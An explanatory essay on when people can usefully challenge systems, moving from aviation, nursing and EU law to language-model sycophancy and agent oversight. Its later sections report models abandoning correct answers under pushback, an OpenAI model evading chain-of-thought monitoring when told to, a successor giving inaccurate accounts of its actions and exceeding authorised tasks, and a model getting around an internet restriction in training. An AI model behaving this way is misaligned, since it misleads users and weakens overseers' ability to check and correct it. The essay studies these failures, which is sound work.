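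In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defines *psychological safety* as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did these things tended to perform better. The study collected most of its data at one point in time, so success may also have made some teams feel safer. Even a team that feels safe can't do much about a faulty system if none of its members can see the supplier's records.

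Airlines have gone further and turned challenges into a procedure. In December 1978 the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing gear problem. His crew mentioned the fuel several times but didn't make him understand how little was left. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American investigators blamed the captain for not responding to his crew's warnings, but also criticised the crew for not getting their concern across.

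Accidents like this one led airlines to adopt *crew resource management*, training that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. Under a common procedure called the *two-challenge rule*, if the pilot who is flying ignores two clear challenges about a dangerous deviation, the other pilot assumes something is wrong with him and takes control. Some airlines also teach a series of increasingly blunt warnings, so that a first officer who starts with a polite question knows what to say next. Many let either pilot call off a landing, and the one who is flying must then climb away before discussing it.

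The American regulator also tries to make it safer to report mistakes. Since the 1970s pilots have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. A pilot who promptly reports her own unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

It is harder to show how much safer all this has made flying. In *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* (2006), Salas, Wilson and colleagues found mixed results for learning and behaviour, and too little evidence to say whether the training reduces accidents. Crew members also still stay silent despite the training. Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline for *Silence That May Kill* (2012), and the crew recalled speaking up in only about half of the situations where they had thought it necessary. Many had kept quiet to avoid damaging their relationships with colleagues.

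A cockpit is also a favourable place for a challenge. A first officer can read the fuel gauge herself, the captain faces the same danger she does, and they can usually climb away and try the landing again. A nurse who doubts an AI diagnosis may have nothing similar to check, and if she and a doctor disagree, it may be weeks before anyone knows who was right. A hospital could easily copy the two-challenge rule, but it would also have to find ways for staff to check a diagnosis themselves and to reconsider it safely.

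### Disagreeing with an AI system at work

Bannon's article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes an American cancer nurse who received an alert that her patient might have sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because he had leukaemia, which can produce a similar blood count. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor agreed to override it, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode it and turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, as the protocol required. She had good reason to doubt the alert and a formal way to object, but the risk of discipline made objecting unattractive.

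The law can create a similar risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed it, compared with 73% when the system had detected it. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%.

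These jurors had some reason to be harsher, since a warning from a good system is evidence that a careful radiologist should consider. But they judged a single case in which the system was right, and didn't see the false alarms that the radiologist might have correctly dismissed. A radiologist who expects to face such a jury is safer agreeing with every warning, and her patients undergo unnecessary scans as a result. However, the jurors read short descriptions of invented cases, and real juries hear much more evidence.

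In better conditions, staff can correct a system that has gone wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers could compare the score with the details of each report, and their job was to make a decision, not just carry out the recommendation. This protected some families, but correcting individual decisions does not find or repair the fault.

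### What European law provides

European law gives some of these protections to staff, and others to the people a system affects. The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and medicine.

Under Article 14, companies that develop such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state.

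Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Some of the sub-postmasters' disputes went back a decade or more, so logs kept for only six months would have been of limited use to them.

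Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but not critical infrastructure.

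Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is older and goes further in one respect, because it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

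| Provision | Conditions it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Grounds for doubt; a way to stop the system | Whether the work can go on without it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Standing for those who oversee the system; a route to the provider and the authorities | Whether other staff can object |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Grounds for doubt for the people affected | Whether anyone must reconsider the decision |
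| GDPR, Article 22 | Standing for the people affected; a human reviewer | Whether the reviewer can check the output, and what happens meanwhile |

None of the four provisions directly protects a person from punishment for raising a doubt. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. That may help a nurse who reports that her hospital has ignored its duties, but probably not one who only thinks a diagnosis looks wrong, because a wrong diagnosis isn't necessarily a breach.

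Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a loan. Courts still have to decide how heavily a lender must rely on the score for this to apply.

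The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, hospitals and employers can adopt the same practices voluntarily.

Even when fully in force, these provisions would do little about another case like Horizon. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 probably wouldn't apply either, because investigators and lawyers at the Post Office decided whom to prosecute, even though they took Horizon's figures as fact. The sub-postmasters needed someone to examine the evidence behind a human decision, and neither law gives a general right to that.

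### When a right to object has no power behind it

Critics of such laws argue that a formal right to object can be worse than useless if it hides people's lack of real power. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, since a person seems to be in control. They also let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility by blaming that person when something goes wrong. Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

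The Horizon case supports the critics. A sub-postmaster could phone a helpline and try to rebut the presumption in court, and the High Court held in 2019 that her contract had always obliged the Post Office to investigate shortfalls properly. Having these options on paper may have made it easier for a court to believe that a shortfall she hadn't successfully challenged was real. Williams' findings also suggest that the Post Office didn't need more complaints to learn about the errors, since people there already knew or should have known.

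But the same history shows why formal rights can still be worth having. The claimants won their first main judgment by relying on their contracts, and they got the error records through the ordinary disclosure rules. Those rights were nearly useless to one person running a shop, but they became powerful when hundreds of people used them together with lawyers and an expert. Critics could fairly reply that nobody should need a group action to correct a shop's accounts. That seems to be a reason to strengthen these rights rather than abolish them, for example by letting trade unions or patients' groups bring complaints and see error records.

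An organisation can also check whether its objection procedure has any effect by tracking how many objections led to a change, how long they took, and what happened afterwards to the people who made them. If reviewers have considered 200 objections and upheld none, either the system is remarkably good or the reviewers aren't really checking. If each objection had even a 5% chance of being right, the chance that competent reviewers would reject all 200 would be about 1 in 30,000. To find out which explanation is right, the organisation could add objections to outputs it knows are wrong, without telling the reviewers, and see whether they uphold them.

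## Do language models and AI agents give useful answers when questioned?

A person who doubts a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can type "Are you sure?" and get a reply within seconds. She doesn't need a helpline or a supervisor, and nobody will punish her for asking. Some of the five conditions for safe questioning therefore seem easy to meet. But the reply comes from the system she doubts, so it is useful to her only if the system responds differently when it is wrong than when it is right.

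Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, and a user challenges every answer. One, the pliable model, changes 60% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones. The other, the selective model, changes 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones.

| | Pliable model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers dropped | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers dropped | 40 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
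| Chance that a dropped answer was right | 77% | 20% |
| Chance that a kept answer is right | 83% | 95% |

Before the user challenges an answer, it has an 80% chance of being right. The selective model is 16 times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one, so if it drops an answer, the chance that the answer was right falls to 20%. The pliable model is only 1.2 times as likely to drop a wrong answer, and the chance falls only to 77%, so the user learns much less. The user would learn nothing about which answers were right by challenging a model that always or never changed them.

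Whether to accept the new answer is a separate question. Even if the pliable model replaced every wrong answer it dropped with a right one, it would gain 12 right answers and lose 40, so its accuracy would fall from 80% to 52%. On the same assumption, the selective model's accuracy would rise to 92%.

### Right answers that models abandon

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user, even when the user is wrong. Philippe Laban and colleagues measured one form of it in *Are You Sure?* (2023). They gave models classification tasks, challenged each answer, and recorded whether the final answer differed from the first. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. In another 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across commercial assistants. According to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), they traced it partly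 to the human judgments that developers use in training, because people sometimes reward a reply for agreeing with them.

Those models are now obsolete, but some small models still behave much the same way. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time when challenged. When their first answer was wrong, they corrected it only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

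Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when a challenge improves accuracy. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons for wrong ones. A challenge helps on average only if the model's initial accuracy is below

c / (c + k)

For the two small models, this threshold is about 23% to 25%, so routinely challenging them would lower their accuracy unless they were already wrong on at least three quarters of the questions.

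Lee also found that the effect of a challenge can depend on how much a model may write before it answers again. He challenged four small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of general exam questions correctly. When it could write at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy barely changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, or about 15 corrections and 9 new errors for every 100 questions, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

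Tran found much less benefit with short factual questions. One small model made 81 errors that it didn't correct when first asked to answer again. Asking repeatedly fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. When given the option to decline, the model declined to answer 94% of these questions, but also 62% of those it had answered correctly both times, so declining was only weak evidence of an error.

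The results may differ partly because a model can rework a calculation if it has space, but can't work out a forgotten name in the same way. Tran also asked for brief answers, and Lee's results suggest that this would hide some corrections. When Tran supplied the right answer, the model accepted it for 75% to 95% of the persistent errors, but this doesn't help users who don't already have the answer.

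A user can give the model evidence instead, though this can also do harm. Tran added one retrieved sentence to trivia questions. Sentences containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while sentences without it corrected at most 16% and could make models abandon as many as 70% of their correct answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that a wrong suggestion with a plausible justification from another model reduced relative performance by 34%, against 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting wrong suggestions. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that rebuttals with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, while simple rebuttals caused the most changes from wrong to right. A user who has only a vague doubt may therefore do better to state it plainly than to argue for it.

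### Which current models are selective?

Newer and larger models often hold their position better. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong et al., 2025) found that larger models and models trained for reasoning were generally less sycophantic than others in the same family. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) tested 14 models by challenging their claims in 2,310 invented scenarios. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A low rate doesn't show that a model abandons only the claims it should, because a model that keeps its claims even when they are wrong would also have a low rate.

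Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, come closer to measuring selectivity. They replayed the same conversations with and without a line of pushback to separate its effect from changes the model would have made anyway. Six commercial models also answered arithmetic questions that required them to follow two counters through many rounds and decide whether one had passed a threshold.

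Two Anthropic models reacted to challenges in opposite ways. When the user expressed mild doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 65 percentage points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. It showed fresh calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% under most of the civil challenges, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any work. When the user asserted the opposite answer, it was 16.5 percentage points less likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Taken literally, this makes Haiku's dropping an answer slight evidence that the answer was right.

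A model's response to questioning also depends on the kind of challenge. On moral questions, where Huang and Zhang didn't treat any answer as correct, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38 points, while mild doubt raised it by only 5. For Haiku, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the ranking under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking under simple doubt. So a user who has seen a model keep its answer when she disagrees still can't assume that it will respond well to "Are you sure?" Most of the models ran with little or no extended reasoning and might behave differently with more.

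*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) found that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't by itself show that it accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. Training a model never to back down could improve its sycophancy score while making its replies less useful.

### Confidence and polite wording

A model's apology is poor evidence that its answer was wrong. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, 85% of replies validated the user, for example with praise or an apology, but 65% kept the original claim. A third contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found similar ambiguity in five languages when users asserted something false. Affirmative phrasing often obscured the models' disagreement, and how they phrased it was related to how well they corrected people's beliefs. Someone who reads only the first line of such a reply could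 think the model agrees.

People also misjudge how confident a model is. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which researchers can estimate from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the two. If a model gives an answer a 70% probability and readers think it has a 90% chance of being right, the gap is 20 points. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine reports that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

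As mentioned earlier, longer explanations make people more confident, and Lee's models needed longer replies to correct themselves. The extra text that helps a model correct some errors may therefore make the remaining errors more convincing.

Asking a model "How sure are you?" may not reveal how reliable its answer is. In Tran's experiments, one model reported lower confidence as the conversation continued, even while its accuracy stayed the same or improved. Another measure of its confidence, based on the probability it gave to the words of its answer, often rose at the same time. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions.

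A user might instead ask the question again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to try this. The researchers asked models about the latitude of cities and then offered advice from a fictitious second model. One model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see the original and 33% when it couldn't. Yet the models also gave opposing advice more weight than probability theory would justify, so the same model could favor its first answer too much and also overreact to criticism.

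Starting a new conversation avoids the first problem, but the same model can make the same mistake twice, so agreement between two conversations is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Repeated mistakes would explain why a new conversation corrected none of Tran's 81 errors.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A user can ask a model for its reasons, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one of Huang and Zhang's conversations, Haiku gave a correct answer at the end of a 54-round calculation. When the user disagreed, Haiku said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a different, wrong number.

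Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects an answer by planting a mistake in the reasoning. If the answer never changes, the reasoning probably didn't affect it. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet flawed calculations presented as its own, and had the user dispute the result in two ways. Sonnet corrected the flawed calculation in 57% and 38% of its replies, but abandoned a correct calculation in only 6% and 4%, so it responded at least partly to what the calculations contained. However, it was less likely to drop a wrong answer that came with a flawed calculation than the same wrong answer alone. Not all of these results held up with new problems or with Haiku, so they don't establish how models treat their reasoning in general.

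Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they reply. Developers read these steps, usually with the help of other programs, to look for misbehaviour that the final reply wouldn't show. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this check valuable but "fragile".

In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report, which describes a "substantial decrease".

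These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, so they don't show that Astra does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is probably good news, but if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, some of the drop could be because misaligned behaviour was harder to detect. The same problem arose with the hospital units where nurses reported fewer errors.

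According to Fortune (2026), some experts worry more that other companies will adopt Astra's reported design, a "looped Transformer", which can process information repeatedly before it produces text. Later models might then do all their reasoning in a form that people can't read. People could still check such a model's answers against independent evidence, but they would lose one way of finding out why it gave them.

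### An update can change what a challenge is worth

A user who has learned how a model reacts to doubt may not notice when an update changes that reaction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues describe the updated model as overly flattering and agreeable. Even if people asked the same questions as before, the model's agreement no longer meant the same thing.

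Excessive flattery is easier to notice than a model dropping more of its right answers. Suppose an update makes the selective model drop 20% of its right answers when challenged, instead of 5%, and changes nothing else. The chance that a dropped answer was right rises from 20% to 50%. A user who challenges five right answers a week would see the model drop about one a week instead of one every four weeks. Unless she checked those answers elsewhere, she wouldn't know they had been right, and she might think the model had become better at admitting mistakes.

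This kind of failure also produces few complaints, because people have little reason to object when the system agrees with them. Lee's results suggest that a company could make challenges less useful without introducing a new model, just by shortening replies to save money. Developers can repeat the same challenges to known right and wrong answers after every update, which would reveal such a change sooner than waiting for users to notice.

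### How closely people watch agents

An *AI agent* produces text and also takes actions, such as editing files or running programs. If an action is a mistake, the user may have to undo it, so it matters whether she questions the action before or after the agent takes it.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the study covered millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Resilient Cyber reports that users approved 93% of requests.

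A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users were paying attention. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal. A careful user might refuse all 20, along with 50 harmless ones she didn't want. Another user with the same approval rate might refuse 70 at random and catch only one or two of the bad ones.

Users can also turn off Claude Code's requests for approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. The interruption rate was 5% after about ten sessions and about 9% among experienced users, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

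This may be healthier than the complacency in the flight simulator. Experienced users may have stopped checking routine steps while remaining ready to step in, roughly as *Caveat Usor* recommends. But part of the rise in interruptions may come from the change of settings, because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or interrupt it because they have changed their minds. A passage from the study, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but also says that people may partly just be adjusting the default settings to their preferences.

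The interruption rate alone can't show how many harmful actions people missed. To measure that, a researcher would have to plant harmless errors in an agent's work and count how many the users caught. Users probably have more opportunities to miss something now. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest runs without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median run stayed at about 45 seconds, so most users still had frequent chances to check the work.

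### When the agent's own account is unreliable

After a long run, a user may depend on the agent to tell her what it did. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model gave inaccurate accounts of its actions in some tests. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's release, planned for October, after internal tests.

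Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports a trade-off described by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short, but it could also keep going without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Users may tire of an agent that asks about every obstacle and end up approving everything, but they have fewer chances to object if it rarely asks. Developers can't choose the right balance just by measuring how many tasks the agent finishes.

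Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the model before it. The planned successor then did worse, so a user with good reason to trust one version could have been wrong to trust the next. OpenAI noticed because it tested the new version before release. The public accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped or how inaccurate its reports were.

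Asking such an agent "Did you stay within my instructions?" could leave the user worse informed. She needs a record that the agent didn't write and can't alter, such as a history of changed files or a bank statement, much as the sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's error log. A separate program can monitor that record for her, but someone still has to act on its warnings. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
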